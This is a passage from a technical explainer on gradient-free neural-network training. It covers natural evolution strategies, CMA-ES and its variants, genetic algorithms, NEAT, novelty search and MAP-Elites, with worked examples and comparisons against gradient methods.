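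Wierstra and colleagues show that this goes wrong because σ has to shrink for the search to locate a peak precisely, but both changes are divided by σ. At σ = 0.01, the candidates lie within a few hundredths of the centre, yet the formula multiplies the step by 100, so an update eventually overshoots and the search has to start again. At σ = 100, the search barely moves. In a test on the simple function z², with 10 candidates per step and a small learning rate, the search still failed to settle on the minimum. A smaller learning rate or a larger population only delays the problem.

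The ordinary gradient measures the size of a step by how much the numbers μ and σ change. But moving the centre μ by 1 hardly changes a distribution with σ = 100, while a distribution with σ = 0.01 moves so far that it barely overlaps the original. The natural gradient measures the step by how much the distribution changes, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. For a shift of 1 in the centre, the divergence is 1/(2σ²), which is 0.00005 when σ = 100 and 5,000 when σ = 0.01. The natural gradient is the direction that raises J the most for a given small divergence.

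To compute it, multiply the ordinary gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix, the average of ∇log p times its own transpose. For a single weight, this matrix has the entries 1/σ² for μ and 2/σ² for σ, and zeros elsewhere. The changes become

change in μ ∝ σ · F · ε

change in σ ∝ σ · F · (ε² − 1)/2

Now the steps shrink along with σ. The second line widens the search when the good candidates were more than one standard deviation from the centre, and narrows it when they were closer. Wierstra and colleagues keep σ positive by multiplying it by an exponential instead of adding the change directly. Their version for large problems learns a separate σ for each weight, and its computation per candidate grows only in proportion to d.

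If σ is fixed and equal for all weights, the natural gradient is σ² times the ordinary one, so using it only changes the learning rate. Salimans and colleagues tried adapting σ, saw no benefit and kept it fixed. The natural gradient makes a bigger difference when the search also learns how the weights interact. Youhei Akimoto and others showed in 2010 that CMA-ES, which Hansen had developed from separate rules of thumb, follows an approximate natural gradient.

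## How does CMA-ES work, and how large a network can it train?

A plain evolution strategy draws its candidates from a round cloud. In a long, narrow valley of the loss surface, a wide cloud puts nearly all the candidates on the walls, while a cloud small enough to fit between the walls makes slow progress along the floor. CMA-ES learns to stretch the cloud along the valley and to turn it if the valley runs diagonally. *The CMA Evolution Strategy* (Hansen, 2016) describes the algorithm and its default settings.

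The search distribution has three parts: a mean m, which is the centre of the cloud; a step size σ, which sets its overall scale; and a covariance matrix C, which sets its shape. C is a d × d matrix whose diagonal entries give the variance of each weight and whose other entries describe how each pair of weights varies together. C starts as the identity matrix, so the cloud is round at first.

### One generation in a narrow valley

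Each generation starts by drawing N candidates:

xᵢ = m + σyᵢ, where yᵢ = C^(1/2)zᵢ

Here zᵢ is a list of d independent standard Gaussian numbers, and C^(1/2), the matrix square root of C, stretches and tilts the round cloud. The default population size is

N = 4 + ⌊3 ln d⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. This gives 6 candidates for two weights, 24 for a thousand and 45 for a million.

Take a loss of 25(a − b)² + ¼(a + b)² for two weights a and b. It has a valley along the line a = b with its lowest point at (0, 0), and the curvature is 100 across the valley and 1 along it. The search starts at m = (10, 10), where the loss is 100, with σ = 1. Six candidates, sorted by loss, might look like this:

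| Change y | Weights tried | Loss | Share r |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1.2, −1.0) | (8.8, 9.0) | 80.2 | 0.64 |
| (−0.5, −0.3) | (9.5, 9.7) | 93.2 | 0.28 |
| (0.8, 0.9) | (10.8, 10.9) | 118.0 | 0.08 |
| (0.3, −1.4) | (10.3, 8.6) | 161.6 | 0 |
| (−0.7, 0.9) | (9.3, 10.9) | 166.0 | 0 |
| (1.0, −0.6) | (11.0, 9.4) | 168.0 | 0 |

The better half of the population determines the new mean. The candidate in place i gets a share rᵢ proportional to ln((N + 1)/2) − ln i, and the shares add up to 1. The average step and the new mean are

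⟨y⟩ = Σ rᵢyᵢ

m ← m + σ⟨y⟩

In the example, ⟨y⟩ is (−0.84, −0.65). The mean moves to (9.16, 9.35), and the loss there is 86.5.

### Controlling the step size

CMA-ES sets σ by looking at several generations together. If successive steps point the same way, fewer and longer steps would cover the same ground, so σ should grow. If they cancel each other out, the search is jumping back and forth, and σ should shrink. To tell these cases apart, the algorithm keeps a fading sum of past steps, called an evolution path:

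s ← (1 − c)s + √(c(2 − c)q) · C^(−1/2)⟨y⟩

The constant c sets how quickly old steps fade, and q = 1/Σrᵢ² is the effective number of candidates in the average, about 2 in the example. Multiplying by C^(−1/2) undoes the stretching, so that a step along the valley counts no more than an equally likely step across it. With these factors, s has the length of a standard Gaussian vector, about √d, if the ranking is pure chance. The algorithm compares the actual length with this expected length, χ:

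σ ← σ · exp((c/k)(‖s‖/χ − 1))

where k is a damping constant close to 1. After the first step in the example, the path has length 1.26 and χ is 1.25, so σ barely changes. If C stayed the same and the next step were identical, the path would reach 1.96 and σ would grow by 19 per cent.

*CMA-ES evolution strategies and covariance matrix adaptation*, another tutorial, presents this rule alongside Rechenberg's older one-fifth success rule. Hansen calls path length the best measure he knows when the mean combines several candidates, but warns that it fails to find good step sizes when the fitness is very noisy. This matters for reinforcement learning, where the same weights can score very differently between runs.

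### Learning the shape of the valley

A second evolution path records steps without undoing the stretching:

p ← (1 − c′)p + √(c′(2 − c′)q) · ⟨y⟩

The covariance matrix then becomes a mixture of its old value and two new terms:

C ← (1 − c₁ − c₂)C + c₁ppᵀ + c₂ Σ rᵢyᵢyᵢᵀ

The product yyᵀ is the d-by-d matrix of products of every pair of entries in y, including each entry with itself. Adding it to C makes steps like y more likely in the next generation. The c₂ term is called the rank-mu update, after Hansen's symbol for the number of selected candidates, and it uses the whole better half of the population. The third candidate in the example moved along the valley but away from the minimum. It still helps stretch the cloud in the right direction, because yyᵀ is the same for y and −y.

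The rank-mu update also loses information by ignoring the sign of each step. Suppose the search alternates between steps of (1, 5) and (1, −5). The rank-mu update would mostly stretch the cloud in the second direction, although the search only makes progress in the first. In the path p, the 5s largely cancel and the 1s add up, so the term with c₁, the rank-one update, stretches the cloud in the direction of lasting progress.

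For two weights, the defaults give c₁ = 0.15 and c₂ = 0.06. After one generation, the cloud in the example is 23 per cent longer than it is wide, and its long axis is within 7 degrees of the valley floor. The current default also gives the worse half of the population negative shares in the update of C. In the example, all three rejected candidates had left the valley sideways, so the negative shares would narrow the cloud across the valley.

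The ideal cloud for this valley is ten times as long as it is wide. The best C for a quadratic loss is proportional to the inverse of the loss's matrix of second derivatives, and using it in effect turns the valley into a round bowl. Newton's method uses the same matrix, but CMA-ES estimates it from rankings alone. Hansen reports strong empirical evidence, but no rigorous proof, that C approaches this ideal. He says adapting C can reduce the number of evaluations on badly scaled problems by orders of magnitude.

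CMA-ES updates C using steps measured from the old mean. Suppose the old mean was 0 and the best three candidates on a steady one-dimensional slope land at 1, 1.5 and 2. Their mean squared distance from the old mean is 2.4, so the search widens and speeds up. Their variance around their own mean is only 0.17. Some related algorithms use this variance instead, which makes them narrow the search while still on the slope and stop too early.

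### Invariance and the natural gradient

CMA-ES uses only the ranking of the candidates, so any change to the fitness function that preserves their order leaves every step unchanged. If all the candidates have the same score, the ranking contains no information, and Hansen advises stopping and reformulating the fitness function.

Rotating the landscape and the starting point together also leaves the algorithm's behavior unchanged. The tilted valley above, where Adam would fail, is therefore no harder for it than a valley that runs along a single weight. The same holds for any stretching or shearing of the search space, provided that the starting C changes to match. Nobody knows the right C in advance, so in practice the search has to learn it before it performs equally well on the original and transformed landscapes.

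The link to the natural gradient is easiest to see with one weight. Leaving out the evolution path, Hansen's general form of the covariance update becomes

C ← C · (1 + c₂ Σ rᵢ(zᵢ² − 1))

In natural evolution strategies, the natural gradient changes σ in proportion to σF(ε² − 1)/2, so the variance σ² changes in proportion to σ²F(ε² − 1). CMA-ES updates the variance by the same expression, with rank-based shares in place of the fitness F, and its update of the mean matches in the same way. CMA-ES also adds two evolution paths, which don't follow from this derivation.

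### The cost of a full covariance matrix

For a network with 1,000 weights, the covariance matrix has a million entries and takes up 4 megabytes in single precision. For a million weights, it has 10¹² entries and takes up 4 terabytes, or 2 if the program stores each pair of equal entries only once. For a language model with 7 billion weights, it would take up almost 200 million terabytes.

The amount of arithmetic also grows with the square of the number of weights, d. Hansen gives the algorithm's own running time, on a processor from the early 2000s, as about 3(d + 5)² × 10⁻⁸ seconds per candidate. That is 0.03 seconds for 1,000 weights and more than eight hours for a million. Newer computers are much faster, but the time still grows quadratically.

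Learning the matrix also takes many evaluations. By Hansen's rule of thumb, a reliable estimate from a single generation would need about 40 candidates per weight, or 40,000 for a network with 1,000 weights. CMA-ES needs only 24 per generation because it accumulates information slowly over many generations. Its learning rates are of order 1/d² per candidate, so learning a general shape takes on the order of d² evaluations. For a million weights, at a millisecond per evaluation, that is about 32 years of running the network. The main exception is a landscape with one long axis, where the evolution path reduces the number of evaluations to the order of d.

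Several variants save memory by restricting the shapes that the cloud can take. Raymond Ros and Hansen introduced the separable version in 2008, which keeps only the diagonal of C. Low-rank versions add a few tilted directions to that diagonal. Limited-memory versions, which Ilya Loshchilov introduced in 2014, store a few dozen past search directions and rebuild the stretching from them whenever they draw a candidate. With illustrative settings of 10 extra directions and 45 stored ones, the requirements compare as follows:

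| Version | Numbers stored | Memory for a million weights | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | d² | 4 terabytes | nothing |
| Separable | d | 4 megabytes | all tilted valleys |
| Low-rank | 11d | 44 megabytes | tilt in more than 10 directions |
| Limited-memory | 45d | 180 megabytes | any shape that the stored directions don't capture |

The separable version can also learn faster, since it has only d numbers to estimate. But it is no longer invariant to rotation, so, like Adam, it can't correct for a tilted valley. In the example, it would keep the cloud round.

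### Small networks

In *World Models*, a well-known example of keeping the search small, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent to drive a simulated racing car from images. One network with 4.3 million weights compressed each image into 32 numbers, and another with 422,000 weights predicted what would come next. Backpropagation trained both on recordings of random driving, without any rewards. The controller needed only 867 weights to turn the networks' outputs into steering, acceleration and braking, and CMA-ES trained these weights on the reward. Its covariance matrix fits into 3 megabytes. Each generation had 64 candidates, and each candidate drove 16 times to average out random differences between tracks.

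The agent scored 906 on average over 100 random tracks, where 900 counts as solving the task. The best earlier result was 838. A controller that saw only the compressed image, without the predicting network's state, scored 632, so the large networks contributed a lot to the result. Ha and Schmidhuber did not train the same controller with another optimizer, so the experiment can't show how much CMA-ES contributed. They chose CMA-ES because it was known to work for up to a few thousand parameters.

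Everse (2022), in *Neuro-GOMEA*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, did compare optimizers on the same networks. The task was the parity of two to six input bits, and the networks had one hidden layer and at most 227 weights. Everse compared Adam, Adam with random restarts, an evolutionary algorithm called GOMEA, and BIPOP-CMA-ES, which restarts CMA-ES with a mixture of large and small populations. Most settings had around 1,000 runs per method. The outcome depended on the activation function:

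- With ReLU units, the evolutionary methods could train smaller networks than Adam. For two inputs and two hidden units, CMA-ES always succeeded, while plain Adam succeeded in only about a third of runs.
- With sigmoid units, Adam generally did better, and CMA-ES began to struggle at four or more inputs.
- With step functions in both layers, Adam never found a solution because its gradient was zero. Both evolutionary methods trained these networks, GOMEA more reliably than CMA-ES.

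However, Adam with restarts also solved the smallest ReLU task every time. A network with 12 weights has so few possible behaviours that repeated guessing works. CMA-ES's advantage on step functions is more convincing, because restarts hardly helped Adam there when the task had more than two inputs. But Everse tested only true gradients, not the straight-through estimator that people normally use for such networks. All the methods did poorly with many inputs and a small hidden layer.

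*NeuroEvoBench* (Lange, Tang and Tian, 2023) compared ten evolutionary methods on nine tasks, including robot control, simple video games, image classification and adding up numbers in a sequence. The networks had between 3,425 and 52,984 weights. The benchmark used the separable version of CMA-ES. A full covariance matrix for the largest network would have taken up 11 gigabytes.

Lange and colleagues tuned each method's settings with 50 trials of random search. No evolution strategy performed best overall, though as a group they generally beat the genetic algorithms. They also found that results on small standard test functions did not predict results on networks. CMA-ES earned much of its reputation on such functions, so its strength there doesn't guarantee an advantage in training networks.

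### Language models and small search spaces

A language model has far too many weights for CMA-ES, so researchers first reduce the problem to a small number of adjustable quantities. *Hyper-ES*, a 2026 paper on language-model reasoning, explains that estimating the covariance makes sense only if the population provides enough information for the number of dimensions.

Model merging is one way to apply CMA-ES to a large network. It combines the weights of several trained models into a new one, for instance by averaging them in some proportion in every layer. In 2025, Takuya Akiba and others at Sakana AI published work that used CMA-ES to search for these proportions. They merged a Japanese language model with models trained for mathematics to get one that could solve mathematics problems in Japanese. The search adjusts only these proportions, and each evaluation involves building and testing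 the merged model.

*Black-Box Optimization of Mixed Binary-Continuous Variables* (2026) adds an on/off switch for each of 291 layers. A layer's proportion matters only if its switch is on, which leaves about 147 proportions to tune on average. CMA-ES scored 88.1 per cent on 97 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 86.5 per cent for random search. This is weak evidence that CMA-ES helped, because the difference is one or two questions, all from the development set.

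*ESSA* (Korotyshova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) used CMA-ES to fine-tune language models. It first used ordinary gradient training on worked examples to train low-rank adapters (LoRA), which keep a model's weight matrices fixed and add a correction to each, written as the product of two thin matrices. It then split each thin matrix into directions and singular values, which set the strength of each direction. CMA-ES changed only the singular values. For a model with 7 billion weights and adapters of rank 8, that meant training 1,792 numbers (28 layers × 4 matrices per layer × 2 thin matrices for each × 8 singular values).

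The main comparison was with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used gradient-based reinforcement learning method. On GSM8K, CMA-ES scored 86.7 per cent and GRPO training the same kind of adapter scored 82.3. In a separate comparison using smaller adapters, CMA-ES and GRPO scored almost the same, at 85.3 and 84.7. GRPO training all the weights scored 87.0. On an instruction-following test, CMA-ES scored 55.5 per cent, ahead of GRPO training adapters at 48.3 but far behind GRPO training all the weights at 69.2. The small search space therefore seems to limit what the model can learn on some tasks.

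CMA-ES needed 2.7 times as many answers from the model as GRPO on adapters in the main GSM8K comparison, and 14 times as many on the instruction task. But its candidates run independently, without a backward pass. On 128 GPUs, CMA-ES brought a model with 32 billion weights to a target accuracy 7.8 times as fast as GRPO did. Korotyshova and colleagues did not adjust GRPO's batch size for that many GPUs, so better-tuned GRPO might narrow the gap.

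They also tried other gradient-free methods on the same strengths. MATH500 is a set of harder math problems. ARS (augmented random search) is closely related to the plain evolution strategy.

| Optimizer | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain evolution strategy | 89.3% | 73.6% |
| ARS | 88.4% | 75.4% |
| CMA-ES | 86.7% | 70.6% |
| Random search | 84.2% | 63.6% |

CMA-ES improved fastest early on but finished behind both simpler strategies. It used one starting step size throughout, while the other methods had theirs tuned. Korotyshova and colleagues conclude that adapting the covariance is not necessary here.

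The d² rule suggests why. The GSM8K run tested 96 candidates in each of 51 generations, or about 4,900, while learning the shape of a 2,000-dimensional space takes on the order of 4 million candidates. At Hansen's default learning rates, 51 generations would replace less than 0.1 per cent of the starting matrix. The cloud would have stayed almost round, and CMA-ES would have worked much like a plain evolution strategy that adjusts its own step size.

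CMA-ES is better suited to problems with only a handful of numbers to tune. In *Bi-EZP* (2026), a language model writes a formula that predicts how good a network design will be without training the network, and CMA-ES tunes the formula's coefficients. The score for a set of coefficients depends on how well the formula ranks the designs, so it changes in jumps and has no useful gradient.

Hyperparameters, such as the learning rate of a training run, are a similar case. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) describes a system in which CMA-ES proposes the settings for every trial. On 30 per cent of trials, a language model receives the proposal together with the current mean, step size and covariance matrix, and may replace it. A model with 27 billion weights replaced every proposal it received, and one with 0.8 billion replaced 95 per cent. CMA-ES then learns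 from the results of all the trials, including those where the language model chose the settings. The designers chose CMA-ES because its state is easy to describe to a language model. The mean is a concrete set of hyperparameters, the step size is one number, and the covariance matrix is a labelled table.

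## What do genetic algorithms and the search for novelty add?

Evolution strategies, including CMA-ES, use the scores of many candidates to compute one new centre. A genetic algorithm instead copies the best candidates and changes each copy a little, so it can follow several different solutions at once. Suppose the fitness has two equally high peaks, at w = −3 and w = 3, and the population has found both. Averaging the best candidates puts the new centre near 0, while a genetic algorithm keeps copying candidates from both peaks.

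In practice, the separate lines often don't last. *The Basics* notes that most of the survivors tend to gather around one local optimum over time.

### Four million weights without a gradient

Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neuroevolution*, tested a deliberately simple genetic algorithm on Atari video games. The network had over 4 million weights and chose its moves from the pixels on the screen. The algorithm works as follows:

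1. Create 1,000 networks with random weights.
2. Let each network play a full game, and use the game score as its fitness.
3. Keep the 20 best networks as parents.
4. Make 1,000 children. Each is a copy of a randomly chosen parent, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.002 added to every weight.
5. Let the top 10 networks play 30 more games each, and carry the one with the best average over unchanged. Return to step 2.

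The extra games in step 5 make it less likely that a network survives through one lucky score. There is no crossover.

The 4 million weights take up 16 megabytes, but a list of random seeds is enough to store a network. Its weights are its first ancestor's random weights plus all the mutations since then:

θₙ = θ₀ + σε(s₁) + σε(s₂) + ... + σε(sₙ)

Here ε(s) is the noise generated from seed s, and one more seed generates θ₀. At 28 bits per seed, a network from generation 500 takes up about 1,750 bytes, roughly 9,000 times less. The list grows with the number of generations, regardless of the network's size. But this compression works only for networks that evolved this way.

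Such and colleagues compared the genetic algorithm's results on 13 games with published scores for two gradient-based methods, DQN and A3C. DQN trains a network to predict the future reward of each action, and A3C is a policy-gradient method. They also ran a random search, which generated networks as in step 1 and kept the best. The table shows three of the genetic algorithm's best games and three of its worst.

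| Game | DQN | A3C | Random search | Genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite | 797 | 191 | 1,164 | 4,536 |
| Venture | 163 | 23 | 488 | 969 |
| Skiing | −13,062 | −10,911 | −7,679 | −6,502 |
| Enduro | 729 | −82 | 36 | 60 |
| Asterix | 4,359 | 22,140 | 1,197 | 1,850 |
| Assault | 4,280 | 5,475 | 649 | 714 |

The genetic algorithm beat DQN on 6 of the 13 games, A3C on 6, and an evolution strategy on 6. It needed about four hours on one powerful desktop computer, while DQN needed 7 to 10 days. By the paper's estimate, it also used a fifth of DQN's computation, because it has no backward passes. When Such and colleagues ran it six times longer, which took slightly more computation than DQN, it won 7 of the 13 games.

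So the two performed about equally at similar compute, but the longer run used 30 times as many game frames as DQN. This is acceptable in a fast simulator, but not on a physical robot, where every trial takes time. The comparison also used the original DQN, without the improvements that other researchers had already made to it.

The genetic algorithm beat random search on every game, so selection helped. But random search also beat DQN on 3 games and A3C on 6. On Frostbite, one randomly generated network had a median score of 3,170 over 200 test episodes, about four times DQN's average. Some of these games were evidently easier than they had seemed from the scores of gradient-based methods, which makes the genetic algorithm's wins on them less impressive.

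The genetic algorithm did much worse at teaching a simulated humanoid to walk, taking about 1,500 generations to reach a score that an evolution strategy reached in about 100. Evolution strategies also generally did better than genetic algorithms in the *NeuroEvoBench* comparison.

### Why crossover can break a network

Crossover is meant to let a child combine the strengths of two parents, but it often damages neural networks. Consider a network that should output 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It can do this with two hidden units, an OR unit that is on if at least one input is 1 and an AND unit that is on if both are. The output is OR minus AND.

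The order of the hidden units makes no difference to the output, so one parent may store them as (OR, AND) and another as (AND, OR). Now make a child from the first unit of one parent and the second unit of the other, along with their output weights. The child has either two OR units or two AND units:

| Inputs | Both parents | Child (OR, OR) | Child (AND, AND) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
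| 01 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 2 | −2 |

Crossover between two networks that both solve a task can produce children that cannot solve it, because the parents may have the same hidden units in different orders. Researchers call this the competing conventions problem. A layer of n hidden units has n! equivalent orders, which is more than 3.6 million for ten units.

### Growing a network with NEAT

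The problem is worse if the parents also differ in structure. *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* (Stanley and Miikkulainen, 2002) introduced NEAT, a method that makes crossover possible in this case. NEAT gives each new connection a number, which the connection keeps when a network passes it to its offspring. During crossover, NEAT lines up the parents' connections by number instead of position. If both parents have a connection, the child gets the weight from either one at random. If just one parent has it, the child gets it only if that parent is the fitter one.

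Evolution starts with networks that have no hidden units, so there are few weights to search at first. Some mutations add a connection between two existing units, and others insert a new unit into an existing connection. For example, if the connection has a weight of 0.7, the new unit gets an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 0.7, so the network's behaviour changes only slightly.

Even so, a new structure usually lowers the fitness until evolution has adjusted its weights. To keep it alive in the meantime, NEAT divides the population into species. For small networks, it measures the distance between two of them as

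distance = number of unmatched connections + 0.4 × average weight difference

and puts them in different species if the distance is above 3. The number of offspring that a species receives depends on its average fitness. Suppose an old species has 145 members with an average fitness of 10, and a new one has 5 members with an average of 8. The new species gets 67 of the next 150 places. If offspring were proportional to total fitness, it would get only 4.

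Stanley and Miikkulainen tested NEAT on balancing two poles on a moving cart. The network had to infer the speeds of the cart and poles. NEAT needed about 33,000 evaluations on average, compared with 169,000 for ESP, the best earlier method, which evolves networks with a fixed structure. But ESP got stuck and had to restart about four times per solution. Without the restarts, it needed about as many evaluations as NEAT, so NEAT's advantage was that it got stuck less often.

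They also tested NEAT with parts removed one at a time, on an easier version of the task in which the network received the speeds as inputs. The averages leave out failed runs.

| Version | Evaluations | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Full NEAT | 3,600 | 0% |
| No crossover | 5,557 | 0% |
| Random starting structures | 23,033 | 5% |
| Random starting structures, no species | 25,600 | 25% |
| Fixed structure with 10 hidden units | 30,239 | 80% |

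Crossover helped, but starting with small networks and growing them helped far more. The full version's solutions for this task never had more than four hidden units, so the results are weak evidence about networks with millions of weights.

NEAT also has to list every connection separately, which becomes impractical for large networks. An indirect encoding instead stores rules for building the network. In HyperNEAT, every unit has a position in space, and NEAT evolves a small second network that takes the positions of two units and outputs the weight between them. This small network can set all one million weights between two layers of 1,000 units, and it easily produces regular patterns such as symmetry. HyperNEAT greatly improved the evolution of robot gaits, according to Such and colleagues. Stanley and Miikkulainen had earlier warned that indirect encodings can bias the search in unpredictable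 ways.

### When the score leads away from the goal

Improving the score can also lead a search into a dead end. Lehman and Stanley (2011) studied this problem, known as deception, in *Abandoning Objectives*, using a simulated robot in a maze. The closer the robot finished to the goal, the higher its fitness. Some dead ends lay near the goal, while the correct route first led away from it. Even an accurate gradient leads into the dead end here. The smoothing in an evolution strategy doesn't help either, unless some candidates already get far enough along the correct route to score better.

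Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal and rewards networks for doing something new. It describes each network's behaviour by a few numbers, in this case the robot's final position, and computes

novelty = average distance to the k most similar behaviours

where k was 15. The comparison covers the current population and an archive of behaviours that were new when they first appeared. A robot that stops in a crowded dead end gets almost no reward, while the first robot to get past a corner gets a large one.

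NEAT evolved the networks in every run, and only the rule for choosing parents changed. In the last column, selection was random.

| Maze | Novelty | Closeness to goal | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs solved | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tested |

Novelty search needed about 18,000 evaluations on average to solve the medium maze, while a search that rewarded closeness to the goal needed about 56,000. On the hard maze, the goal-based search did no better than choosing parents at random.

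Removing the outer walls almost eliminated the advantage, because robots could keep finding new places to stop in the empty space outside. Novelty search therefore needs a limited range of possible behaviours, and it also needs a good description of them. The robot's final position describes behaviour in a maze very well, since the goal is a position. When Lehman and Stanley described behaviour only by the distance to the goal, the success rate on the hard maze fell to 11 of 40. The amount of detail mattered less, and recording 200 positions along the robot's path worked about as well as recording only the last.

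In a second task, a two-legged robot had to learn to walk. Novelty search produced robots that walked 4.0 metres on average, compared with 2.9 metres when the reward was the distance walked. Lehman and Stanley point out that novelty search does not tend to refine a solution once it finds one, and suggest using an ordinary fitness function for that.

Such and colleagues repeated the maze experiment with images as input and a network of over 4 million weights. Their genetic algorithm reached the goal when it rewarded novelty and got stuck in a dead end when it rewarded closeness to the goal. The evolution strategy did even worse, failing in 8 of 10 runs to get through a narrow corridor near the start. The researchers think it failed because an evolution strategy maximises the average score of its candidates, and most candidates hit the corridor's walls even when a few get through.

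DQN and A2C, a close relative of A3C, failed too. But they used only their standard ways of exploring, and Such and colleagues acknowledge that better exploration might have let the two algorithms match novelty search. One way to improve exploration is to add an exploration bonus, an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. In 2018, Yuri Burda and others added such a bonus to PPO and beat the average human score on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards on which the original DQN had scored zero. This shows that a search can reward novelty and still use gradients, though the result can't be compared directly with the genetic algorithm's because the game was not among the 13 above.

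### Keeping the best of every kind

Quality-diversity methods look for solutions that are both different and good. The best known is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe in detail. The user chooses some features, such as a robot's height and weight, and divides each into bands. Ten bands for each of the two features make a grid of 100 cells. After filling some cells with random solutions, the algorithm repeats three steps:

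1. Pick a filled cell at random and make a mutated copy of the solution in it.
2. Measure the copy's performance and features.
3. Put the copy in the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or holds a worse solution.

A tall, heavy robot competes only with other tall, heavy robots, so it can survive even if it is slow. Its descendants may later be the fastest in another cell.

Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on small networks that had to recognize patterns in an eight-pixel image. MAP-Elites sorted the networks into a 512 × 512 grid by the length of their connections and how clearly they divided into modules. Over 20 runs, it filled more of the grid than three other methods with the same number of evaluations. It also found better individual networks than a conventional evolutionary algorithm that selected only for performance. Mouret and Clune call these data preliminary,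 but the result fits the maze experiments, since this task is probably deceptive too.

The main drawback is the number of evaluations needed, because the grid grows quickly as features are added. Six features with ten bands each make a million cells. Vassiliades and Mouret argue in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (2018) that the best solutions for different cells probably have much in common and lie in one part of the search space. A search that uses this similarity could need fewer evaluations.

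The idea is now also used beyond neural networks. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from 2025, stores computer programs in an archive partly inspired by MAP-Elites and uses language models to rewrite them.

### Evolving the structure and training the weights

Evolution can also choose a network's structure, and backpropagation can then train the weights. A connection either exists or doesn't, so the loss has no derivative with respect to that choice. Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018) used this combination to design image classifiers in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*. Each candidate was a design for two small modules, which the full network repeats many times.

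The population held 100 trained networks. At each step, the algorithm picked 25 at random and copied the design of the most accurate one, usually changing one connection or one operation. It trained the new network with gradients, added it to the population and removed the oldest network. If it removed the worst network instead, a network that was accurate only because of a lucky training run could stay and produce many offspring. Because the algorithm eventually removes every network, a design survives only if it does well each time the algorithm retrains it.

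Real and colleagues compared this method with random search and with reinforcement learning, in which another network learns to propose designs. Each method had five runs, and each run trained 20,000 networks on 450 GPUs over about seven days. Evolution and reinforcement learning both beat random search. Evolution improved fastest at first, and by the end its designs were about as accurate as those from reinforcement learning and needed less computation to run.

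The best evolved design scored 82.8 per cent on ImageNet, a standard test of recognizing objects in photographs. This was only slightly more than the 82.7 per cent scored by an earlier design of about the same size, found by reinforcement learning. A larger version of the evolved design, with 469 million weights, set a record of 83.9 per cent. A single search took over 3,000 GPU-days, most of them spent training the candidates. Methods such as *Bi-EZP* try to avoid this training time.

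In *Decoupling Search and Learning in Neural Net Training*, Vegesna and Dahal (2025) first evolve the numbers that a network's intermediate layers should output for each training image, so that the later layers give the right label. They then use gradient descent to train a network to produce those numbers. At the last intermediate stage, the search covers only 2,304 numbers per image, far fewer than the network has weights. On three small image datasets, the trained networks came close to the accuracy of ordinary gradient training but did not beat it. They had three times as many convolutional layers as the network used in the search, because the evolved outputs were hard to reproduce.

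## Which gradient failures do gradient-free methods cure?

Evolution strategies, CMA-ES and genetic algorithms don't use a backward pass, so they avoid any failure that arises there. But they learn about the task only from differences between scores. If the gradient fails because the score hardly changes with the weights, or changes in the same way whatever the right answer is, a gradient-free method has the same problem.

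### Flat stretches and jumps

A gradient-free method can train a network whose loss is flat or jumps, if the candidates it tries don't all get the same score. If the loss has a single step, the perturbation scale σ should be about as large as the distance to that step.

The search becomes much harder if several weights have to change at once. Suppose ten weights each lie one unit below a threshold, σ is 1, and the network scores a point only if all ten cross their thresholds. Each weight crosses with probability 0.16, so all ten cross in about one candidate in 100 million. If the network instead earns a point for each weight that crosses, candidates average 1.6 points, and the search gets a signal for every weight from the start.

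A wide σ can also carry the search across a narrow trap. It doesn't help if the score is misleading over a long distance, as in the maze where the correct route first leads away from the goal.

Gradients usually vanish because the early weights really do have little effect on the network's output. In a stack of twenty sigmoid layers whose weight matrices don't stretch any vector, the gradient shrinks by a factor of at least 10¹² on the way back, and any change in the early signal shrinks by at least as much on the way forward. Perturbing the early weights, as an evolution strategy does, therefore hardly changes the score. Very wide noise in the later layers might make their weights large enough to pass the signal on, but residual connections solve the problem with far less computation.

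Exploding gradients are easier to avoid, because an update based on ranks has a similar size however steep the loss is. Gradient clipping also limits the step size, though, and needs only one backward pass.

### Chaotic simulations

In a chaotic simulation, the variance of the pathwise gradient grows exponentially with the number of steps. An evolution strategy avoids this because its estimate contains no Jacobians. If every score lies between −B and B, the contribution of one candidate, Fε/σ, has an average squared length of at most

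B²d/σ²

where d is the number of weights. The length of the simulation doesn't appear in this limit, except that B may grow if the score adds up rewards over time.

For example, let B = 1 and σ = 0.1, and suppose the variance of the pathwise gradient is e^(2λT) with λ = 0.1. For 1,000 weights, the limit is 100,000, and the pathwise gradient becomes noisier than that after 58 steps. For a million weights, the limit is 100 million, which the variance passes after 92 steps. In a long enough chaotic simulation, scores are more informative than the pathwise gradient, even for a large network.

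The estimate may still be too noisy to use. The noise in the formula above grows with d, but Metz and colleagues point out that a bounded loss also limits the slope of the smoothed loss. That slope is never more than 0.8B/σ in any one direction. A large network therefore needs many candidates per update.

### Badly conditioned losses

A plain evolution strategy doesn't cure bad conditioning. Take the loss ½(10,000a² + b²) and average it over Gaussian noise of scale σ in both weights. The result is

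½(10,000a² + b²) + 5,000.5σ²

Here the noise only adds a constant to the loss, so the gradient and condition number stay the same. An evolution strategy with an unlimited number of candidates would therefore take the same steps as gradient descent. With a limited number, its steps would also include sampling error.

CMA-ES cures this failure in small search spaces, but it needs on the order of d² evaluations to learn the shape of the valley. *Modeling quantum neural network gradient with reinforcement learning* (2026) calls the computation prohibitive from about 300 parameters, though Ha and Schmidhuber used CMA-ES on 867 weights. The practical limit depends on how long each evaluation takes. For networks with millions of weights, gradient-based optimizers such as SOAP are a more realistic way to correct for curvature.

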